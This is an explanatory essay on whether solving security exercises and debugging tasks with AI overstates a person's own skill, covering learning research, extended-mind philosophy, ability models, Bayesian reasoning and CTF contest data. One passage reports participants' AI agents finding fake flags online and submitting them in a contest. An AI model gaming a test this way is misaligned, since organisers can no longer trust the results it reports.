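# Does solving problems with AI overstate a person's own technical skill, and how can their share of the thinking be measured?

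## Assisted results and a person's own skill

People now use AI systems for technical work they used to do by hand, such as finding security flaws, repairing faulty programs and answering test questions. The system may write a single line of code or do the whole task, but a person hands in the result and usually takes the credit. A good result on a hard technical problem used to be fair evidence that whoever handed it in was good at such problems. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, explains why that evidence has weakened. People's unaided work closely tracks their competence, but a novice using AI can hand in work that looks like an expert's, because part of the competence comes from the system. Two people may then produce identical work and differ widely in how well they understand it, which affects whether they can catch an error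 in it or manage when the AI is unavailable.

### Performance and learning

Long before AI assistants existed, psychologists distinguished what a person does on one occasion from their lasting ability. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews the experiments behind this distinction. It defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that can be measured during practice or right after it, and learning as relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and transfer (the use of a skill in a new context).

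Learning can happen without a visible improvement in performance. In an experiment Tolman and Honzik published in 1930, one group of rats wandered through a maze for ten days without any reward and hardly seemed to improve. On day 11 the experimenters put food at the end, and the rats' errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food there all along. The first group must have been learning the maze before the food appeared.

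The opposite case, in which people do well in practice but retain little, bears more directly on AI help. Rohrer and Taylor taught people to work out the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group finished all the problems on one shape before starting the next, and another got the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later. British postal workers learning to type postcodes showed much the same pattern. Those who crammed their practice into a few days reached a given standard in fewer days, but those who spread it out kept the skill better. The closest earlier parallel to AI assistance is probably physical guidance, in which something steers the learner's movements. In experiments, guidance often cuts errors during training, but learners who have to manage the movement themselves tend to retain it better.

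Learners are poor at noticing this. The postal workers with the better schedule were less satisfied with it because they felt they were falling behind. In one survey, 93% of undergraduates wrongly judged massed study more effective than spaced study. In another experiment, participants learned to recognise painters' styles and then took a test. Mixing the painters had helped them more on the test, but most still said afterwards that seeing one painter at a time had worked better.

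None of these experiments involved AI. The learners did all the practice themselves, and doing well in it could still mislead people about what they had learned. AI adds a second source of error, because the result may not be entirely the learner's own work. It therefore helps to have separate names for the things people can confuse when they see a correct answer.

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does on a task while an AI system is available. *Unassisted performance* is how well the same person does on comparable tasks without one. *Own skill* is the person's lasting ability. Unassisted performance is imperfect evidence of it, because a skilled person can have a bad day or get an unlucky set of questions. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, describe skills as learned behaviours, backed by relevant knowledge, that people carry out to accomplish a task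 effectively. They distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory, which underlie many skills.

*Cognitive offloading* means using a tool to do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself, such as arithmetic with a calculator or route-finding with satellite navigation. With AI, offloading can go as far as *delegation*, which means handing over a whole task or subtask. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the gain in productivity may well make the tool worth using, but it does not show whether the person has become more capable. Getting good results from an AI may also be a real skill, but this *collaborative skill* is distinct from own skill, and a person could have plenty of one and little of the other.

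### Security exercises and debugging

Security testers look for weaknesses in a computer system, with its owner's permission, and show that an attacker could use them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on small versions of this work. The tasks in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* draw on skills such as reverse engineering, which is working out how a program functions from its finished form.

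Many people learn these skills in capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs. A CTF is a legal security competition in which solving a puzzle reveals a secret string, the flag, that earns points. The puzzles cover fields such as cryptography, attacks on websites and the analysis of compiled programs. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, note that universities and companies use CTFs to develop and demonstrate practical skill, and that the contests contribute to recruitment. Players have always used software tools, but with the older ones they still had to identify the weakness, choose the tool, interpret its output and combine the steps into a working attack.

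Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the ability involved as understanding when code is incorrect and why it fails. Like a security exercise, debugging involves repeatedly guessing at a cause and testing the guess. Both also tend to end in a result that anyone can check, by seeing whether the flag is correct or the program runs, but a correct flag doesn't show who did the guessing.

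By late 2026 AI agents, systems that can run programs, read the output and choose their next step, could do much of this work alone. Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest self-contained tasks in the AI Security Institute's set on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. Macaulay and colleagues found that agents reliably solved easy and intermediate CTF puzzles in the three main categories they studied. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run without human help, although the institute had disabled their safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no defenders were watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

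### Three people with the same flag

In a small exercise of a kind that Macaulay and colleagues describe, a web page loads files for visitors and takes each file's name from the web address. The programmer forgot to check that name, so a visitor who types the right characters can read files outside the server's public folder, including one that contains the flag. Security testers call this flaw directory traversal. Three invented people, Hana, Piet and Esme, each have an AI assistant and submit the correct flag.

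Hana sees a file name in the address and suspects that the server does not check it. She tells the assistant to write a request for a file outside the folder. The request fails. She guesses that the server is stripping out the suspicious characters and asks for a version that disguises them, which works. Hana came up with both hypotheses, although the assistant wrote all of the requests.

Piet delegates the task to the AI. He pastes the text of the exercise into the chat and runs whatever comes back. When a command produces an error, he pastes that in too, and after a few rounds the flag appears on his screen.

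Esme asks what can go wrong when a website takes a file name from its address. The assistant explains directory traversal and why a server would send a file that should stay private. Esme then closes the chat and writes the request herself, which takes her four tries.

A scoreboard shows no difference between them. It is much less certain how each would do tomorrow on a comparable exercise without the AI, and the way they worked today is weaker evidence of that than it seems. Hana could probably spot the flaw again but might not be able to write the request. Piet pasted in the task, which he might have done whether he knew nothing about web security or was an expert in a hurry. Esme did the last part alone, but only minutes after an explanation, and the memory experiments give good reason to doubt that success straight after instruction will last. Cash and colleagues describe a similar range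 for a student with a maths problem, who might let the AI submit an answer, review its solution, ask it to explain, or ask only how to approach the problem. They expect the effect on the student to differ among these uses.

### The argument in three premises

The suspicion that AI help makes people look more skilled than they are rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People read success on a technical task as a sign of the solver's own skill.
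2. When an AI system helps, success depends much less on that skill.
3. Users, and the people who judge them, do not discount enough for the help.

So, when people succeed with AI, they and others tend to overstate their own skill.

The argument needs all three. If success with AI depended on skill as much as ever, there would be no reason to discount it. If everybody discounted it correctly, people would learn little about Piet from his flag, but they wouldn't be misled. The conclusion describes a tendency, so it can be false for a particular person. Hana may get exactly the credit she deserves, and if Piet is an expert in a hurry, a high opinion of him is correct whatever he did this time.

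People do not always read success as a sign of skill. A company that pays for reports of security flaws may care only whether the flaw is real. Macaulay and colleagues similarly argue that a CTF held to find the fastest route to a flag is a different activity from one held to develop and certify human skill, even though the two share a format. Premise 1 would be false if people generally cared only whether an exercise was solved. Recruiters comparing otherwise identical applicants would then rate those with solved exercises no higher, and solvers would think no better of their own ability after a success. But an employer who recruits from a contest is relying on the premise.

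To find out whether success with AI still depends on skill, a researcher could test a group without AI, then give everyone the same assistant and a comparable set of exercises. Premise 2 would be false if those who did best alone still beat the rest by about as wide a margin. If the margin shrinks, the result has lost *diagnostic value*, meaning it separates skilled people from unskilled ones less strongly. The answer could easily vary with the task. If an agent can solve an exercise by itself, Piet is as likely to succeed as Hana, however little he knows. If it can't, the person's contribution may decide the outcome. Contest rankings alone cannot settle the question. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at a 2026 event, which may only mean that strong teams adopted AI first.

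The claim about discounting concerns *calibration*, which is how closely a person's estimate of their performance or ability matches the truth. A researcher could test it on users by asking people who have just succeeded with AI how they would do on similar exercises without it, and then giving them those exercises. The researcher could test it on observers by showing them the assisted work and comparing their estimates of the solver with the solver's unassisted score. Estimates that were accurate or too low would refute premise 3. For example, a recruiter who assumes that the AI did everything will underrate Hana. The premise could also hold for one group and fail for the other, since Piet knows that he only pasted, while someone reading the scoreboard sees only the flag.

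Someone who overestimates their score on an AI-assisted test has misjudged the joint result, but may still know how little they could do alone. The only direct test of whether people overestimate their own skill is to ask how well they would do without AI and compare their answers with their unassisted results. For a similar reason, Koch separates output, understanding, calibration and self-assessed ability. Koch's model predicts that AI raises output far more than understanding, and that people revise their view of their own ability roughly in line with output. It also predicts smaller errors in self-assessment among people with independent evidence of their competence, such as expertise in the field or outside feedback. If users without such evidence judged themselves just as accurately, that would count against the model and weaken premise 3 considerably.

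A separate claim is that using AI changes a person's skill itself, not just people's opinion of it. The person might gain a new ability (*skill formation*) or lose one they had (*skill decay*). An assistant might also prevent a skill from forming, which differs from decay because the person never had the skill. Cash and colleagues argue that people acquire and keep skills by practising, so someone who offloads all of the practice risks both failing to form new skills and losing existing ones. They do not think the loss is inevitable, and they expect basic cognitive abilities to be more resilient than particular skills.

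Whether AI use changes a person's skill is a separate question from whether assisted results overstate it. Esme may be learning quickly and still think she is better than she is, while a tester who has let an old skill lapse may know exactly how rusty it is. To test whether AI use changes a skill, researchers could follow people who work with AI and similar people who work without it, and test both groups without AI before and after. If both groups' unassisted performance changed by the same amount, AI use made no difference to that skill over that period. Tsipursky asks for this sort of evidence, particularly on whether people can handle an unfamiliar problem without the tool and whether they can spot a mistake in a convincing AI answer. A change in skill can also affect how much assisted results overstate it. Suppose Piet was once good at this work but his ability is fading. As long as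 he keeps finding flags with the assistant and nobody tests him without it, neither he nor his employer has much reason to revise their opinion of him.

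## Whether skill at working with an AI counts as the user's own

One objection to the worry about assisted results is that someone who reliably gets correct results with a tool they always have is competent at the work, and it hardly matters what they could do without the tool. An accountant whose spreadsheets are always right is competent, and being slow and error-prone on paper would hardly count against them. By the same reasoning, Piet, who pasted a security exercise into a chat and got the flag, can probably get flags tomorrow as well, so an employer who concludes that he can do it is right.

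But the accountant does a larger share of the work than Piet. The spreadsheet adds up columns, while the accountant decides which payments count as income and notices when a total cannot be right. An AI system can do much of the accountant's part too. The objection therefore needs a reason why a tool's work can belong to its user even when the tool does much of the thinking, and philosophers offered one long before chatbots existed.

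### The extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. In their example, a person judges whether a shape on a computer screen would fit a slot, either by rotating the shape in their imagination or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen. In an imagined future, the person could instead use a brain implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers count using the implant as thinking, just as much as ordinary mental rotation. The button does the same computation as the implant, only outside the skull, and anyone who refuses to count it as thinking for that reason alone is assuming that thinking happens only inside the head, which is the point in dispute.

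The example comes from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Kirsh and Maglio, whom Clark and Chalmers cite, calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with a button. Players pressed the button to find out whether a shape would fit, as well as to move it into place.

Clark and Chalmers argue that if something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. In such cases they call for a "spread of epistemic credit", with the person and the tool sharing credit for the result. They treat the two as a single coupled system, which becomes less competent if the tool is taken away, just as it would if part of the brain were taken away.

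The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes this claim about processing from a more contentious one about beliefs. Clark and Chalmers make the second claim with a story about two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Four features of his situation support this:

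- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers regard the condition about past acceptance as debatable and the other three as crucial. An AI assistant on a phone is nearly always at hand and easy to consult, and a user may well believe its answers. But it often gives Piet answers he has never seen before, whereas Otto's notebook holds only what Otto has already learned. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would qualify, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. They allowed that a person's beliefs might reside partly in another person, such as a secretary or an accountant.

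The condition about trust has the odd consequence that the less a person examines an AI's technical work, the more it counts as part of their own mind. Piet accepts the assistant's output automatically, whereas Hana comes up with her own hypotheses and tests them, so by this standard Piet has the better claim to what the assistant produces.

Clark and Chalmers also answer the objection that real thinking must be portable, so that a person can do it anywhere. They say that reliable access is what matters. An engineer who always carries a slide rule has reliable enough access to it, and even the brain is unavailable during sleep or drunkenness. Yet they grant that the portable abilities of brain and body are "of interest in [their] own right", and those abilities are roughly what a person's own skill means. Someone could accept the whole argument, treat Piet and his assistant as one thinking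 system, and still want to know what Piet can do without the assistant.

### Whose success it is

*The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) collects some of the main replies to the argument. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. A pencil, for example, is connected to a mathematician's thinking but does not think. Robert Rupert objects that human memory works differently from a notebook. For example, people tend to remember words better if they produced them than if they only read them. Rupert prefers to say that thinking happens inside the person and relies heavily on tools.

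An AI assistant is a harder case for these critics than a pencil, since it can work through a problem alone. But even if what the assistant does counts as thinking, that doesn't show that the thinking is Piet's. The principle about the shape on the screen tests whether a process is thinking, not whose thinking it is. That was easy to tell in the screen example because the player was plainly in charge.

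Philosophers of knowledge have studied this question of ownership more directly. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. Suppose one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, so that it hits the target. The archer shot skilfully, but that skill is not why the arrow hit. Sosa calls a shot "apt" only if it succeeds because of the archer's skill, and he holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true because of the believer's skill.

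In later work Sosa divides a full competence into three parts. A good driver has a basic ability to drive, which remains even during sleep. To drive well, the driver must also be in the right condition (awake and sober) and in the right situation (at the wheel, on a normal road). The accountant's spreadsheet looks like part of the situation, because it lets the accountant use an existing ability. So does Hana's assistant, which carries out her ideas. But if Piet is a novice, he has hardly any basic ability for the assistant to help him use.

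Duncan Pritchard's work explains how Piet can learn something from the exercise without deserving much credit. In an example Pritchard takes from Jennifer Lackey, a visitor to Chicago asks a stranger for directions and gets correct ones. The visitor now knows the way, but the stranger deserves most of the credit. Pritchard concludes that a person knows something only if their own abilities contribute significantly to their being right, and that being right is an achievement only if those abilities are the main reason for it. Piet may therefore know that the website has a flaw without the discovery being his achievement. Pritchard allows that tools can become part of someone's abilities, but only if the person has properly integrated them into how they form beliefs.

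### Four hard cases

If Piet lost access to his assistant, perhaps because a client banned outside software from its network, Clark and Chalmers would have to say that he had lost a competence, much as he might through a brain injury. Sosa would say that he never had it. All three would expect him to fail the next exercise, so an employer can judge whether he can do the job without settling their dispute. But the employer does need to know how often he will have to work without the AI. Accountants almost never lose access to spreadsheets, which is one reason the question of whether the skill is their own seems pointless for them.

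Suppose the assistant's developer replaces the model overnight with a better one, and Piet solves exercises he couldn't solve the day before. If the assistant is part of Piet, the replacement has made him more competent. Clark and Chalmers could accept that, because a new brain implant would have the same effect. But his competence would then be a poor guide to what he has learned.

A person's contribution sometimes makes up for a weaker model. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people looked for information with assistants that could search documents. Without people, a large model did better than one roughly a ninth of its size, but the difference disappeared when people worked with them. Other research suggests that people contribute less when the AI is the stronger partner. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined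 results from 74 studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that people using AI improved most over their unaided work when the AI was better than they were. A novice working with a strong model may therefore do far better than they would unaided, but worse than the model would alone.

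The AI can also describe, in convincing detail, a flaw that does not exist. If Piet accepts its output automatically, he has a false belief, just as Inga would if she misremembered the address. Hana tests the claim and sees that it fails. Knowing that an AI is accurate overall is not enough to avoid such errors. *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI* (2023) points out that an AI can have blind spots in particular areas even if it matches or beats people on the whole task.

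People may be able to learn when to distrust an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that only ten told participants the right answers. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned whether it had been right, they clearly did worse with it than the better of the two did alone. When they got both explanations and answers, they tended to do better, although that estimate is uncertain. No study assigned the feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. A security exercise gives good feedback in one respect, because it rejects a wrong flag at once, but a tester who misses a flaw in a real system may never find out.

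The remaining case is the hardest for the objection. If anyone with the same subscription could paste in the same text and get the same flag, we learn nothing about Piet from his result. A defender of the extended mind could reply that everyone with a subscription is now competent at this exercise, as everyone with a calculator is competent at long division. Even if that is true, a recruiter could not use that competence to choose between two applicants. The accountant is easier to tell apart from other people, because most of them could not produce a company's accounts even with the spreadsheet program. Whether AI users resemble the accountant in this respect depends on how much people with the same AI differ in what they achieve, which researchers can measure.

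### Measuring ability with and without AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI, using data from 667 people who worked on reasoning problems, including questions about physics and moral reasoning. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The method accounts for difficulty because someone who gets ten hard questions right has shown more ability than someone who gets ten easy ones right.

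The study treats three quantities separately: a person's ability alone (θ), the same person's ability with AI (κ) and the difficulty of the problem (d). The simplest item response model with these quantities has two equations:

P(person *i* solves problem *j* alone) = σ(θᵢ − dⱼ)

P(person *i* solves problem *j* with AI) = σ(κᵢ − dⱼ)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Here x is a person's ability minus the difficulty of the problem, so someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty. Suppose Hana's ability is θ = 1 alone and κ = 1.5 with AI, while Piet's is θ = −1 alone and κ = 1.2 with AI. On a problem of difficulty 0, Hana would succeed 73% of the time alone and Piet 27%. With AI, their chances would be 82% and 77%. Riedl and Weidmann's model is more elaborate and also accounts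 for moment-to-moment changes in how a person deals with the AI.

Riedl and Weidmann estimate that help from OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and help from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. People who were worse at solving problems alone gained the most, but those who were better alone still did best with AI. This result resembles the invented case of Hana and Piet but is less extreme.

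Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give more detail on why the two abilities seem distinct. A model with separate abilities predicted people's answers better than one that treated them as the same, by a margin about five times its standard error. People also did not seem to be merely copying the AI, since they gained even on problems it could not solve alone. Those who gained most on these problems tended to gain most on the problems it could solve (a correlation of 0.80).

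Distinct abilities can still be correlated, as height and weight are. The people who were best at solving problems alone also had the best results with AI help. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells a way of measuring collaboration with AI, therefore goes too far in claiming that skill at solving problems alone does not predict skill with AI.

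Perspective-taking, the ability to work out what someone else knows or assumes, did predict success with AI. People who were better at it did better with AI but no better alone. The AI's replies also improved at moments when a user did more of it. For example, a user might tell the AI that they are a beginner in physics, or ask whether it could be wrong. Riedl and Rosas add that people with a perspective-taking score of zero got no benefit from the AI, but the plausible range for that estimate runs from a clear loss to a gain nearly as large as the average gain on problems the AI could not solve. The researchers measured perspective-taking without trying to change it, so the study doesn't show whether teaching it would make people better at using AI.

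Riedl and Rosas use the results to address a question similar to the philosophers' question about credit. They divide the information that a person and an AI carry about the outcome into four parts: what only the person provides, what only the AI provides, what both provide, and what emerges only when the two work together. They argue that the last part was greater than zero, so some of the success belonged to neither partner alone. But their definition counts knowledge a person had forgotten as part of this joint information if they needed the AI to recall it. Someone assessing the person's own skill might reasonably credit that knowledge to the person.

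The study is weaker evidence about security testing and debugging, because a reasoning problem ends with one answer, whereas finding a flaw usually takes a series of experiments on a running system. The study also used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which are far less capable than the agents of late 2026. If an AI can solve every problem in a test, nearly everyone who uses it will get close to full marks, and κ will barely distinguish between them. A high κ with one model may not carry over to the next. Because the study did not follow people over months of work, it cannot show whether using the AI improved or weakened their ability to work without it.

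*Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) applies an item response model to coding sessions with AI. Its equation is P(success) = σ(wₐ·u − w_d·t), where u describes how the user behaves, t describes the task, and the weights wₐ and w_d determine how much each feature counts. The task term accounts for differences in difficulty, such as between a quick fix to a web page and building a large system. But the equation doesn't separately measure what the user could do without the AI, so it could be used to identify people who get good results with a coding assistant, but not which of them can debug on their own.

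### Which kind of competence a job needs

The accountant both uses the spreadsheet well and understands accounts, so only Piet's case forces a choice between two meanings of "competent". If the word means that a person can deliver a good result, collaborative skill may be enough. A company that pays for reports of real flaws needs nothing more, as long as the AI remains available and somebody can check the reports. An employer hiring someone to get the most out of AI tools also wants collaborative skill. Contest players who know a lot about AI and little about security can honestly claim to be competent in that sense, provided they get better results than others would with the same tools.

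A person needs their own technical skill when they have to work without the AI, for example on an isolated network. People usually mean this skill when they say that someone understands web security or knows how to debug, and a certificate in either subject ought to guarantee it. A person who approves an AI's work before it goes into use needs both their own technical skill and skill at working with the AI. Familiarity with the AI helps them guess where it will go wrong, but they need to know the subject to recognise a mistake that the AI has explained convincingly.

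## What a solved problem shows about the solver

An employer who needs people with their own technical skill often sees only which exercises an applicant has solved, and has to infer the applicant's skill from those. How much a solved exercise should change the employer's opinion depends on how often skilled and unskilled people solve it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to use those two rates to update that opinion.

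### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest and 200 of them are skilled. Without AI, skilled entrants solve a certain hard task 60% of the time and unskilled entrants 5% of the time, so 120 skilled and 40 unskilled entrants solve it. A recruiter who knows nothing about an entrant should estimate a 20% chance that they are skilled. If the recruiter learns that the entrant solved the task, the estimate should rise to 120 out of 160, or 75%.

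If everyone has an AI assistant that raises the success rates to 95% for skilled entrants and 70% for unskilled ones, 190 skilled and 560 unskilled entrants solve the task. Solving it then raises the chance that an entrant is skilled only to 190 out of 750, or about 25%. Skilled entrants still succeed more often, but the task has lost most of its value as a test of skill.

The general formula is:

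P(skilled | solved) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)u)

Here p is the share of entrants who are skilled, s is the rate at which they solve the task, and u is the rate for everyone else. The ratio s/u determines how much a solve should raise the estimate. It is 12 without AI and about 1.4 with it. If it were 1, a solve would not change the estimate. If every task were an independent test of skill, an entrant would have to solve about eight with AI to raise the recruiter's estimate as much as one solve without it. Eight might not be enough in practice, because a model that can do one task can often do similar ones.

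Failing the task with AI is stronger evidence that a person lacks skill than failing it without AI. Someone who fails with AI has a 4% chance of being skilled, compared with about 10% for someone who fails without it.

Recruiters usually don't know who used AI. If half of the skilled entrants and half of the unskilled ones did, a solve would mean a 34% chance of skill, which is much too low for people who worked alone, whose chance is 75%. Which group uses AI matters even more. If only the skilled entrants used it, a solve would mean an 83% chance of skill, making it stronger evidence than if nobody used AI. If only the unskilled ones used it, the chance would be 18%, and a solve would count slightly against the person.

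### Six years of picoCTF

Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, a security learning site with an annual contest and more than a million registered users. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written by the team behind picoCTF, compares its contests from 2021 to 2026. The 2026 contest drew 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams, who solved puzzles 116,127 times in ten days. About 4,300 of the participants were middle or high school students.

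The hard puzzles are there to separate strong players from the rest. Across the whole field, the solve rate for them was between 5% and 7% in earlier years and rose above 18% in 2026. Near the top of the ranking they stopped separating anyone:

| Year | Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Share finishing within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
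| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The 2022 contest had more puzzles, so its points gap is not directly comparable with the others. In 2026 all of the top fifty teams solved every puzzle, and only their finishing times determined their order. They also had less time than most earlier teams, because the organisers cut the contest from 14 days to 10 in 2025.

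Teams also solved the hard puzzles far sooner. The first correct answer to a hard puzzle came an average of 309 minutes after the start in 2021 and 29 minutes in 2026. The median fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026.

Newcomers also solved more hard puzzles. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, between 20% and 26% of active first-time entrants solved at least one. In 2026, nearly half did, and almost a quarter solved three or more, compared with 6% in 2021. Among US middle and high school teams, the share that solved at least one hard puzzle rose from about a fifth to a half in a single year.

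Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause, and they consider three other explanations. One is that the puzzles became easier. They reply that the 2026 set used kinds of flaw that had taken players days in earlier contests. That reply relies on the organisers' own judgement of difficulty, and testing the puzzles on people without AI would have been a better check. Another explanation is that somebody leaked the flags. There is good reason to doubt this, because past leaks produced late bursts of solves among lower-ranked players, whereas the fast solves in 2026 came as soon as the contest opened, on new puzzles and among top-ranked players.

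The last possibility is that 2026 attracted more talented or better-resourced people. Kearns and colleagues argue that such an intake would have raised performance across the board, whereas returning users improved less than before. But their main measure for returning users is percentile rank, which strong newcomers would push down, so the argument does not rule out a change in who took part. AI is a more convincing explanation because other contests saw similar jumps, and a sudden supply of human experts is unlikely to have reached all of them at once.

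Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools people used, but they found automated scanning in the logs and wrong answers arriving faster than anyone could type. Some participants wrote to complain that their AI agents had found fake flags online and submitted them. This shows that some people were using agents, but not how many of the successful solves came from agents.

Among people who returned for a second contest before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. In an online summary, Kearns and colleagues say the gap remains after they account for how long people had been on the platform, and conclude that people can now get the right answer without building the skill.

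The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. The earlier group contains 800 people, all of whom moved from the 2021 contest to the 2022 one. In 2022 the organisers also expanded the beginner track, which temporarily raised newcomers' results on hard puzzles. The later group has 3,824 people and probably includes more casual players.

Percentile rank also depends on how everyone else performs. Suppose a student solves ten puzzles one year and beats 60% of the field, then learns a lot and solves fifteen the next year. If newcomers with AI typically solve sixteen, the student's rank falls although their skill has grown. A student who learned nothing and delegated every puzzle to an agent would probably rise in rank. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They also found less improvement on hard puzzles, which the use of percentile rank cannot explain, but nobody tested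 either group without AI. The picoCTF record is therefore poor evidence about whether solvers are learning, although it does give good reason to think that a solve now reveals less about the solver.

### The dispute over contest rankings

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player whose team regularly finished in the top ten of leading contests, argues that open online contests no longer measure human skill cleanly. A team can write a program that starts one AI agent for every puzzle, leave the agents running for an hour and then work on the puzzles they haven't solved. Its rank therefore depends partly on how many agents it can afford. The essay argues that the ranking isn't a good test of skill with AI either, because most of the software for running the agents is free to download.

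BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest with easy to medium puzzles, shows how quickly AI can change a person's rank. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that only one team came close to solving everything in 2025, while 16 teams solved everything in 2026. The author, playing alone, came fifth in 2025 and estimates that they would have come 75th in 2026 without AI, though nothing suggests that they had become worse at security.

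In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) go further in wanting to retire contests made up of separate puzzles. Their own agent ranked first at two events in 2025, and they say the format no longer measures meaningful expertise. However, Kearns and colleagues point out that the agent's lead came mostly in the opening hours and did not always last until the final standings.

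The best evidence on the other side comes from *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training and runs a large contest for corporate teams. It reports that 54 teams in the 2026 contest registered accounts for AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 but only 16 of the next 75. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Pogorelec concludes that the people who brought AI help were the ones who needed it least. If so, the contest resembles the favourable case in the worked example, in which skilled entrants are the main users of AI and a good result remains strong evidence of skill.

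These figures identify strong teams by their rank in the same contest, so a middling team that agents lifted into the top 25 would look like a strong team that uses agents. The count also misses players who consulted an AI from an ordinary account, so the agents' 4.6% of the points may greatly understate how much AI contributed. To separate the players' skill from the AI's help, Hack The Box would need a measure of skill from outside the contest, such as the players' scores on a test without AI.

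An earlier Hack The Box event, in November 2025, allows a more direct comparison because teams with AI agents and teams without them attempted the same 36 puzzles. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the two groups' solve rates on each puzzle and averages the ratios. Across all active teams, those with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of those without. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top 25% of each group, 2.3 among the top 10% and 1.69 among the top 5%. The best team without AI solved all 36 puzzles, four more than the best team with AI.

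AI helped the weakest teams most, which makes a solve weaker evidence of skill. But the effect was milder than in the worked example. If AI had multiplied the unskilled entrants' 5% solve rate by 3.2, to 16%, while still raising the skilled entrants to 95%, a solve would have meant a 60% chance of skill instead of the example's 25%. These ratios are rough, because teams chose whether to use AI and the top 5% of the 120 active AI teams is only about six teams. AI also did not help every weak team. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

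How much a ranking reveals therefore depends on how hard the puzzles are for current AI. At the most difficult contests, such as DEF CON, the hardest puzzles carry the most points, and Include Security says the puzzles AI cannot solve still decide who wins. But fewer such puzzles remain. Macaulay and colleagues report that AI solved nearly every puzzle about attacking compiled programs in the 2026 qualifier for DiceCTF, one of the hardest contests of its kind. At another event, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 puzzles. One of the remaining three involved a video game on a physical console, and another required players to manipulate the organisers in person. Tasks like these may still distinguish stronger players from weaker ones, though perhaps by different skills from those the contest used to measure.

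The ranking also depends on who enters. An organiser told Macaulay and colleagues that senior players were refusing to compete unless contests banned AI. If skilled people stay away, a smaller share of entrants are skilled, and a good result becomes weaker evidence of skill for everyone who remains.

### Contests whose scores still separate people

Organisers who want scores to reflect skill again can change the scoring or restrict the AI. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, favours new scoring, and the security company OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for experiments with it. Debono argues that the problem is marking each puzzle as solved or unsolved, because once AI can solve nearly all of them, the remaining differences between teams come from luck or from how much computing they can buy. A score without a fixed maximum would still let one team do better than another.

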